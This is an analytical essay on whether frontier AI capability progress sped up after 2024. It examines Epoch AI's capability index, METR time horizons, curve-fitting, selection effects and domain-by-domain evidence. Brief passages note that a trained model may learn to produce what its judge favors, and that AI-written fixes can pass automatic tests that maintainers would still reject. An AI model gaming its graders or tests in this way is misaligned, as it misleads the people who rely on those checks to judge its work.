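Epoch AI describes the frontier as advancing linearly since September 2024. At 14 points a year, going from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 takes about 17 months, compared with just over three years at the earlier, slower rate. The acceleration happened in 2024, and the linear trend since then indicates steady progress rather than further acceleration.

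The published scores show that the frontier rose at a nearly constant rate between the releases of o1-mini and Claude Fable 5. The rate was 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, which came out about halfway through that period, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

The close match is partly luck, though. If we split the period at GPT-5 Pro, which came out two months after GPT-5 and scored only 0.3 points higher, the rates become 12.8 and 18.2.

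A fairer check fits a curve to all 13 record-setters. In the best fit, the yearly rate rises by about 2.6 points each year, with a standard error of about 2.5. The curve reduces the squared error by only a tenth, which is too little to offset AIC's penalty for an extra parameter. The scores up to June 2026 therefore give no good reason to prefer a rising rate to a constant one, but 13 scores over 21 months are too few to rule out a slow rise.

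Two more models set records in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, close to the 165 that the line gives for its release date. Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above the line in November, but Bogaart and colleagues call its score "just one data point".

### Did the whole industry speed up?

Different companies hold the lead at different times, so the frontier's speed depends partly on which company is leading. On the reasoning line, OpenAI made 10 of the 13 record-setting models, Google made two and Anthropic made one. On the non-reasoning line, OpenAI made four, Google made three and Anthropic made three.

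In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the 2024 speed-up was really a speed-up at OpenAI. On this account, Anthropic's models show no break in 2024, but their rate of improvement also roughly doubled in late 2025, with steady progress before and after.

The September scores support the part about 2024. OpenAI's best score rose by about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then by nearly 16 a year between o1-mini and GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's rate of improvement increased much less, from about 12 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 14 a year between that version and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

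Anthropic's later break is harder to see in the same scores. The rate was 23 points a year from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, but only 15 from Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days before Fable 5.

If nostalgebraist is right, each company's progress sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The companies did not all speed up at the same time, and the frontier did not speed up twice. The frontier could rise faster for a while simply because a company that had been behind was improving more quickly and took the lead, even though neither its rate of improvement nor the previous leader's was still increasing.

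## How much does the answer depend on the curve and the period?

If progress has been speeding up all along, a smooth curve would describe it better than a straight line, a bent line or a pair of separate lines, and scores a few years from now would be much higher than at a constant 14 points a year. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight shapes on four measures of capability and judged each by how well it predicted later models' scores.

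### Four measures of capability

One measure was the ECI. Its public scores begin in 2023, so Epoch AI added an older estimate for GPT-3.5 to extend the series back to March 2022. Another measure was the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon. Taking the logarithm turns steady exponential growth into a straight line.

Epoch AI built the other two indices for the report. The mathematics index combines results from FrontierMath, a mock AIME, the hardest level of MATH (an older set of competition problems), and other contests from the site MathArena. It uses the same S-curve as the ECI but fits it to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. As on the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

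The last index comes from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A model can get part of the way on some of these tasks by guessing, and on others nobody can reach 100%. Epoch AI therefore rescaled each result:

rescaled score = max(0, (raw − guessing) / (maximum − guessing))

On a task where guessing gives 10% and the ceiling is 90%, a raw accuracy of 30% becomes 0.25.

These measures overlap. Ho and colleagues list MATH, FrontierMath, the mock AIME and WeirdML among the benchmarks behind their capability scale, from which the ECI developed. A speed-up on both the ECI and the mathematics index would therefore be weaker evidence than speed-ups on two unrelated tests.

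### What each curve predicts

The eight curves differ most in their forecasts. To compare them, suppose an index rises by 14 points a year today and rose by 7 points a year two years ago. We can choose each formula's parameters to match those two rates and then calculate future gains. A single straight line has only one rate, so we give it the average, 10.5 points a year.

| Curve | Formula | Gain in 6 months | Gain in 2 years |
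|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | 5.3 | 21 |
| Separate reasoning and non-reasoning lines | a + bt for each group | 7.0 | 28 |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, then a new slope | 7.0 | 28 |
| Logarithmic speed-up | a + t(b + c × ln t) | 7.3 | 32 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 7.4 | 35 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | 7.5 | 37 |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | 7.6 | 40 |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | 7.8 | 48 |

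Here t is the time since the first data point, which we set at three years ago, and p is 3 in the power law. The gains are our own illustration, not forecasts by Epoch AI.

With separate lines or a single bend, the pace changed in the past and now stays at 14 points a year. On the logarithmic curve, the pace keeps rising, but by less each year. On the quadratic, it rises by the same amount each year, here 3.5 points. On the power law, it rises by slightly more each year, and on the exponential curve it doubles every two years. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a finite date, here a little under five years away, so it can describe real progress only for a limited time.

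The time horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so these shapes represent faster growth than they would on a linear scale. A straight line means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, and an exponential curve means that each doubling takes less time than the last.

The seven curves that match today's rate are 0.8 ECI points apart after six months, well within the uncertainty of a single score. After two years they are 20 points apart, about the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. So a curve that predicts the next few models well can still be badly wrong two years out.

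The list also mostly excludes slowdowns. Epoch AI did not allow the logarithmic and quadratic curves to bend downwards, and only the bent line and the separate lines could have shown a slowdown. This is reasonable for a study of whether progress has accelerated, but it means that Epoch AI mostly compared steady progress with various kinds of speed-up.

### Testing the curves on later models

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely by following their random ups and downs. Epoch AI guarded against this with expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the scores up to a cut-off date and compared the curve's forecasts with all later scores. It repeated this, moving the cut-off forward one data point at a time, until it reached the end of the data.

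The first cut-off was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. These dates gave every curve at least four or five points to start from. Epoch AI measured the errors over several periods of up to a year and chose six months in advance as the main one.

One step for the straight line on the ECI uses the six models that set records from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. A line through their scores rises by 4.2 points a year. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1 within the next six months. The line forecasts 130.2 for o1-mini and 131.3 for o1, but they scored 136.6 and 142.7, so the forecasts are 6.5 and 11.4 points too low. Epoch AI measures error by the root mean square, which here is √((6.5² + 11.4²) / 2) = 9.3 points.

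The straight line's poor result on the ECI is probably due largely to a few forecasts made just before reasoning models arrived, because the line becomes steeper and its forecasts improve once the first of those models are in the data. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, since nobody in June 2024 could have drawn a line for reasoning models, which did not exist yet.

Epoch AI repeated the test with the data prepared in four ways:

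- only the models that set a record when they came out;
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records;
- the best score available on each day, held flat until a new record;
- the best score on each day, with a straight line drawn from one record to the next.

Its main conclusions were the same each time.

### Three speed-ups and one steady line

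The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, though several of the curves that keep getting steeper also did well on each measure. The test is good evidence against a single straight line since 2023, but it doesn't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising.

To decide which curves were close to the best, Epoch AI removed one data point at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions, and ranked the curves again each time. A curve counted as close if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of 20 or fewer records, one trial is at least 5% of the total, so a curve counts as close if removing a single model puts it ahead of the winner. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

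WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. But it warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The late first cut-off, January 2025, also favored the straight line. Because o1-mini and o1 were already out, the line was never tested on predicting the arrival of reasoning models, as it was on the ECI.

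We also tested three of the curves on records set since the report. We fitted them to the ECI records from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in March 2026, and forecast the scores of the next three record-setters, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The actual scores for the first two come from Epoch AI's September data, and the score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

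| Model | Actual score | One straight line | Separate line for reasoning models | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.7 | 158.5 | 159.4 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 160.2 | 161.1 | 165.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 166 | 163.3 | 164.3 | 170.7 |
| Root mean square error | | 2.7 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The separate line did best, although all three of its forecasts were slightly too low. The quadratic was closest in April but nearly 5 points too high by September. A quadratic curves smoothly, so it can't match the flat year after GPT-4 or the sudden rise with o1-mini, and fitting both as closely as possible makes it too steep at the end.

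Three models are too few to decide between the line and the quadratic, and the next model, unlike them, was closer to the quadratic. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, when the quadratic gives about 175 and the line 167. But Epoch AI had changed its method by then, so that score does not belong to the same series.

### Where the record starts

The size of the speed-up also depends on how slow progress was beforehand, which varies greatly with the starting date. Epoch AI's extended table, which goes back to December 2021, shows three periods with very different rates of progress.

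In the first two weeks of December 2021, DeepMind's Gopher scored 104.0 and Google's GLaM scored 109.0. GPT-4 reached 125.8 in March 2023. Between then and GPT-4, the record rose by 17 points a year if we start from Gopher, or 13 if we start from GLaM. Over the 13 months after GPT-4, it rose by only 1.5 points, to 127.3 for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. From then to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it rose by 16.6 points a year, about as fast as before GPT-4.

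On these figures, the record rose quickly, nearly stopped for a year and then rose quickly again. Whether we call this an acceleration depends on how much of the first period we include. The table below keeps the later rate at 16.6 and changes only the starting model.

| First model included | Released | Points a year until April 2024 | Speed-up after April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 9.9 | 1.7 times |
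| GLaM | December 2021 | 7.9 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 4.2 | 4.0 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.4 | 12 times |

These rates use only the first and last scores, so they are cruder than rates from a fitted line. Moving the start date by 15 months changes the speed-up from less than double to twelvefold, even though the scores after April 2024 are the same in every row.

Progress before GPT-4 may have been slower than it is now. Two thirds of the rise from Gopher to GPT-4 happened in the first 14 weeks, when the record climbed to GPT-3.5's 118.6. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the record rose by only 7 points a year. Gopher counts as a record-setter because the table contains nothing earlier, and GLaM came out five days later. Some of the early rise may therefore have come from the table starting to include models that were already the best in the world, rather than from new progress.

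The early scores are also very uncertain. Epoch AI's interval runs from 82 to 110 for Gopher, 89 to 116 for GLaM, 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 115 to 133 for GPT-4. The rate between Gopher and GPT-4 is 34 points a year if Gopher is at the bottom of its interval and 13 if it is at the top. The rate between GLaM and GPT-4 is about 4 points a year if GPT-4 is at the bottom of its interval and 19 if it is at the top. A least-squares fit gives Gopher as much weight as a recent model whose interval is only 3 points wide.

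The speed-up that Ho and colleagues found was also smaller over a longer period. When they added sparse data from before 2023, the later pace was about 1.7 times the earlier one instead of 1.95 times, and the bend moved from April 2024 to the middle of that year. Capability rose by 0.42 units a year over the whole longer period, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. Extending those two rates to October 2028 gives scores of about 3.8 and 4.4, which differ by more than half the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

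Estimates based on the time horizon also differ. Epoch AI found a speed-up of 40% in October 2024. Kwa and colleagues had earlier suggested that the doubling time fell from seven months to four during 2024, a speed-up of 75%.

### The weight of GPT-4

The September 2026 analysis, which found slopes of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, starts at GPT-4 because Epoch AI considered it the first true frontier model in the standard data. Starting there avoids the unreliable early scores, but most of the difference between the slopes then depends on a single model.

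GPT-4 came out almost a year before the next of the ten models used to fit the non-reasoning line, and a point that far from the others can change its slope substantially. Without GPT-4, the line rises by 10.8 points a year and accounts for 99% of the variation in the other nine models' scores. The reasoning line is then only 1.3 times as steep as the non-reasoning line, compared with 2.2 times when GPT-4 is included.

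Including GPT-4 hardly changes the jump between the lines. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.9 points above the non-reasoning line without GPT-4 and 4.7 points above it with GPT-4. The arrival of reasoning models therefore looks like a one-off gain of about 5 points either way, but the size of the change in slope depends heavily on whether GPT-4 is included.

There is no good reason to leave GPT-4 out altogether, since it did come out in March 2023, but its year in the lead was exceptional. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls GPT-4 a genuine outlier at launch. If OpenAI was far ahead of its rivals, the flat year that followed shows how long they took to catch up, and it may be a poor guide to the normal pace of progress before reasoning models.

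Five of the nine models left after excluding GPT-4 came out after o1-mini, and some of them may have benefited from the other changes developers made to training in the same months. If so, the steeper line's slope of 10.8 points a year overestimates how fast progress would have been without those changes.

### Records are a selected sample

All of these trends use models that set a record. Every score contains some error, and a model whose score is too high by chance is more likely to set a record. Later models then have to beat the inflated score, so the frontier looks flat until real progress catches up.

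This may have happened with GPT-4. In the extended table, its March 2023 version scores 125.8 and its June version 121.9, but their intervals mostly overlap. If the June score were the right one for GPT-4, the record would have risen by 5.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, or 5.0 points a year. The near-standstill after GPT-4 would disappear, and the later rate of 16.6 points a year would be about 3 times the earlier rate instead of 12 times.

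The record score also tends to rise as more models compete, even if none is more capable than the others. Suppose that several models are equally capable and that their scores have a typical error of 2 points. With 5 such models, the highest score will on average be 2.3 points above their true level. With 20, it will be 3.7 points above, an increase of 1.4 points. This effect lasts only while the field is growing, so it makes the record rise faster temporarily rather than permanently.

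A line fitted to record-setters also gives more weight to periods with frequent releases. GPT-4's year at the top counts as one data point, while the year that began with o1-mini supplies six. Of the 18 models that set ECI records in the 39 months from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, 13 came out in the final 21 months. The Decoder points out that the jumps between leaders have become smaller and more frequent. The daily versions in the April report correct for this by giving every day the same weight.

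Recording the leading score every day adds no new information. GPT-4 led for about a year, which produces about 350 daily points, but they all come from one uncertain score. A test that treated them as 350 separate measurements would greatly understate the uncertainty, so it makes sense that Epoch AI removed whole blocks of days rather than single days when it checked its rankings.

### How often would the method find a false break?

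Searching for the date of a bend also makes it easier to find one by chance. Ho and colleagues measured this risk by testing their method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up.

In the simulations, capability rose at a steady rate at first, and in some it then rose two, four or eight times as fast from a chosen date. Benchmark difficulty kept rising at its old rate. In a typical set-up, 600 models came out over ten years, and each was tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. From the resulting scores alone, the method had to estimate every model's capability, pick out the models that set new records and fit a line with one bend. It detected an acceleration if the later slope was more than a set multiple of the earlier one, such as double.

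With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two or three months when all models sped up. Noise affected this delay the most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

The method also found accelerations in simulations that had none, on average 38% of the time. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

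We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a single detected break should change someone's mind. After a break is detected, the odds that the acceleration is real are the odds before the test, multiplied by the chance of detecting a real acceleration and divided by the chance of a false alarm. In the table, we assume the method never misses a real acceleration, which is the most favourable case.

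| Belief before the test | 14% false alarms | 38% false alarms | 54% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 72% | 65% |
| 20% | 64% | 40% | 32% |

At the average false-alarm rate, detecting a break would raise someone's confidence in the acceleration from 50% to 72%. Someone who started at 20% would still think there had probably been no change. One detected break is therefore worth taking seriously, but it is weak evidence on its own.

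The simulation results don't apply exactly to the April 2024 bend, because we don't know the false-alarm rate for the noise and number of models in the real data. Each simulated speed-up also began on a single day. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual and would need methods designed to find them.

The release of o1-mini, a reasoning model, could explain a change in 2024, so the case for one doesn't rest on the search alone. When Epoch AI splits the models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups, it uses that release as the date instead of searching thousands of possible bends. The choice still isn't completely independent of the scores, because Epoch AI adopted this split after reasoning models were known to do well. Models released later are a fairer test, and the first three to set records after March 2026 all scored slightly above the reasoning line fitted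 to earlier records.

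## Is the speed-up general or limited to some abilities?

The ECI leans towards mathematics and programming, so a surge in those two fields could have made the whole index rise faster in 2024. METR's tasks are also mostly programming, so the faster rise in its time horizon after 2023 doesn't show that other abilities sped up, though people often cite it as separate confirmation. Testing that would require measures of other abilities, and few of those go back far enough.

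### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and gives them self-contained tasks that a program can mark. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

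chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the time horizon (the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success), σ is the same S-curve as in the ECI, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 would succeed on 86% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success would be 24 minutes.

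This is nearly the ECI's formula, except that a task's difficulty is based on how long it takes people instead of on other models' scores. That makes the time horizon easier to interpret, but it assumes that tasks get harder for AI in step with the time they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

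The best models crossed most of the easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. If Fithian is right, some of the growth in that period was easy to achieve, and METR's chart understates how much progress sped up afterwards.

A model with a two-hour horizon can also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

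### Doubling times before and after 2024

In January 2026, METR (2026) compared the trend in its original measurements with the trend in version 1.1.

| Models included | Doubling time, original | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Doublings a year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 1.9 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.8 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 4.1 |

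The first row for version 1.1 uses the original figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. All three periods end at the same time, so every row includes the recent models that show fast progress, and none covers only the years before 2024.

We can estimate the speed-up by splitting METR's record at the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which has a horizon of 3.6 minutes in version 1.1. From GPT-2 to that model, the horizon grew about 90-fold in 4.0 or 4.7 years, depending on which GPT-2 release we count from, so it doubled every 7 to 9 months. From that model to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it grew 89-fold in just over two years, doubling every 3.8 months. If we lower Opus 4.5's horizon by 20%, as METR's later correction did for some recent models, the doubling time becomes 4.0 months.

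So the pace roughly doubled, but the size of the change again depends on GPT-4's measured horizon. In the original measurements, the same version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 8.5 minutes. The earlier doubling time is then 6 to 7 months and the later one is 4.8 months, a speed-up of only 30 to 50%.

That is close to the 40% acceleration from October 2024 that Epoch AI found in the original measurements. Fifteen models in its published table set records. When we fit a line to them with a bend in mid-October 2024, the horizon doubles every 6.6 months before the bend and every 4.6 months after it, a speed-up of about 43%. Only six of the fifteen came out before the bend, and two of those are GPT-2 and GPT-3.

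Errors in the human completion times probably matter less than the choice of tasks and models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain. For example, counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, but it does so for old and new models alike. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, which could also change the doubling time.

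### The newest models exceed the task set

METR needs tasks that a model often fails to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Version 1.1 has few such tasks for the newest models, as METR wrote when it published that version in January. In its February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

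This made the estimates much less reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the task set was nearly saturated and the times for the longest tasks were often guesses. The point estimates imply that the horizon doubled every two months. The bottom of the interval implies almost no progress, and the top implies a doubling every three weeks.

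In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, to its time-horizon measurements and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The mid-2026 horizons therefore can't show whether progress was still speeding up.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. It presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is no faster than the 89 days (2.9 months) that METR gave in January for models from 2024 on. The task sets differ, so the comparison isn't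 evidence of a slowdown, but it doesn't support the idea that the pace is still rising.

### Do time horizons confirm the ECI?

Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.85 between capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon. Some of that fit arises only because both measures rise over time, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Epoch AI's December 2025 tables include 26 models with both an ECI score and one of METR's original horizons, which allows a rough comparison of the two measures. By our calculation, the ECI accounts for 89% of the variation in the models' log horizons, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 4.8 ECI points, close to the 5 points that Epoch AI gave when it launched the index. If we remove the effect of release date from both measures, the ECI still accounts for two thirds of the remaining variation, so the two measures have more in common than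 a rise over time.

The ECI matches time horizons less closely among strong models. For the 14 models that score above 140, it accounts for only about half of the variation in horizon. The June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 146, three points more than Claude Opus 4, but its horizon is 39 minutes, compared with 86 minutes for Claude Opus 4.

The time horizon is still not an independent test of whether progress sped up in general. METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have clear criteria for success and are scored by a program. Many of the ECI's benchmarks test similar skills, and the companies training the models put great effort into those skills. The two measures would therefore agree closely even if progress had sped up only in those skills.

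The high rank correlations that Epoch AI found between benchmarks also don't show whether the speed-up is general. Models can rank in the same order on two abilities even if one ability is improving twice as fast as the other.

### Why checkable answers could explain the speed-up

The leading explanation for the speed-up starts with how developers train reasoning models. A model tries a problem many times. A program runs the model's code or compares its final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Because these checks take very little time and compute, a developer can repeat the process across a huge number of problems. A person or another model has to judge each attempt at an essay or a business plan, which is slower, and the model being trained may learn to produce what the judge favors instead of better work.

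Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account that reinforcement learning drove the gains in code and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Reasoning models also use more computation on each answer, which should help most where a model can test its own steps, for instance by running its code and reading the error message.

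If this is right, and the training does little for other skills, then code and mathematics should have sped up in late 2024 while tasks that need judgement continued at their old pace. If the training carries over to other skills, those should have sped up too, perhaps later and by less. Models could be much worse at judgement than at code in either case, so we can't use a low score on a judgement task to decide between them. We need to know whether the rate of improvement changed, which requires several scores on the same test from before September 2024 and several from after.

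The mathematics index fits the explanation, since it sped up when reasoning models arrived. WeirdML fits less well, because it showed no speed-up even though a program can also mark its machine-learning tasks. This is perhaps due to its restricted conditions.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. On this view, part of the speed-up after 2024 came from a kind of training that started with a small budget, which a company can multiply by ten much more quickly than a large one. That part of the speed-up should fade as the training gets expensive.

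### Cybersecurity, where an attack either works or fails

Cybersecurity should be among the domains that gained most, because a program can check whether an attack succeeded. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a modified ECI method to combine about fifteen benchmarks into a separate cybersecurity index. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack.

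Epoch AI first adjusted the scores on some of the tests. ExploitGym has 898 real weaknesses, but its creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of them allow the attack the test asks for. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, so a model that succeeds on 300 weaknesses gets 51% instead of 33%. The results hardly change if the perfect score is set at any level from 50% up.

Since early 2025, the leading scores on this index had followed a straight line. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partner organisations in April 2026 was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). There was no comparable jump on the general index. Claude Fable 5, which set the record on that index in June, was within a point of the line for reasoning models.

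One domain can improve sharply while the overall index stays on trend. But the cybersecurity trend line starts after reasoning models arrived, so it can't show whether progress in that domain sped up in 2024. One model far above the line could also be a one-time jump, and only its successors can show whether the rate of progress has changed. The first of them, Claude Mythos 5, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests.

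Finding new weaknesses is a different skill from exploiting known ones, and Epoch AI could find no unsaturated benchmark for it. It looked instead at how many serious weaknesses 21 organisations reported. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. These increases may overstate how much the models improved, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for its partners to search their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, and raised four false alarms.

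### Computer use and driving

The broadest comparison of domains is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimates time horizons from other people's benchmarks. In March 2025, the horizon for operating a computer through its screen or browser was about 50 times shorter than in other domains. Some of this gap may have had little to do with intelligence, because on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, misplaced mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures its creators examined.

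Yet the horizon for computer use was doubling about as fast as the others, and METR put it roughly two years behind mathematics and code. That lag is consistent with the 50-fold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or two years at one doubling every 4.3 months. This is evidence that fast progress extends beyond code and mathematics, though not very far, since a program can usually check whether a computer task ended in the right state.

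The pace varied a lot in other domains. The horizon doubled about every 3 months on the mock AIME, a mathematics test, and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. Driving is a poor test of the explanation, because Tesla's system isn't a language model and has a different history. Progress in every domain fitted exponential or slightly faster growth, and METR saw no stagnation. But a single doubling time for each domain can't show whether the pace changed in 2024.

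For vision, Khoja and Hiscott report a large gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. This result also cannot show whether progress sped up, because two scores give only one rate of improvement.

### Professional work

Models do worse on real work than on benchmarks, and real work is harder to grade. In a March 2026 note, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. A model can learn to pass the tests without learning what else the maintainers want.

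In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None of them, including the two models at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. A high ECI score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a model is ready for a job. But the test covers only a single date, so it doesn't show how fast AI is improving.

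OpenAI and Google have also measured the length of tasks their models can complete in the companies' own research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these internal horizons, at 80% success, with horizons that forecasters had predicted from ECI scores. For the same models, the predictions were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. Naam also compares the internal horizons with the 26.7 hours predicted for September's best model, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons were therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

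These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. A horizon of 26.7 hours is beyond the range that METR can measure reliably, so it is extrapolated from the link between the ECI and time horizons. Naam also considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so even an excellent model would have a very short measured horizon.

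Naam's more relevant claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If the slower growth continues, it would be good evidence that AI is improving faster on benchmarks than on messier work. So far the evidence covers only four months, all long after the change in 2024.

### Judgement and writing

METR's November update included two tasks chosen because they need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results match what the explanation predicts about the level of ability. But zero useful designs, like a score of zero on FrontierMath, can't show how fast models are improving, because they could be improving quickly without yet producing a design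 anyone would call useful.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks people confuse poor performance with slow improvement. Todd argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that models are improving rapidly at nearly everything and are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He reasons that tasks are checkable to different degrees, so the same training still works on the harder-to-check ones, but more slowly. He also argues that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Todd allows that progress may be slower than average in research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

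This is a good argument against the view that progress is confined to code and mathematics, but it doesn't yet show that the speed-up is general, because an ability can improve quickly for years without its pace changing. The lag Todd describes also makes the question harder to answer now. If writing and judgement follow the same path as code about two years later, the change that appeared in code in late 2024 would appear in them in late 2026, and hardly any of the scores needed to detect it would exist yet.

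## Could the scale or the choice of benchmarks create the speed-up?

To say that progress doubled in speed, we have to assume that a point means the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. If points near 150 are easier to gain than points near 130, the ECI will rise faster as models get better, even if they improve at a steady rate. The ECI could also rise faster because the tests behind it changed. Older models were tested mostly on exam questions, while newer ones are also tested on hard mathematics problems, coding and agentic tasks.

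### Order and equal steps

Measuring acceleration means comparing two gains, which requires an interval scale. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts. An ordinal scale gives only the order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who was faster but not by how much. Second place may be a tenth of a second behind first, and third a minute behind second.

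Suppose the best model scores 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years. The table shows these scores and their equivalents on two other scales that keep the years in the same order.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Minus one divided by the score | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

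Progress speeds up in the first row, stays steady in the second and slows down in the third. If all we know is the order of the models, we have no reason to prefer one row to another.

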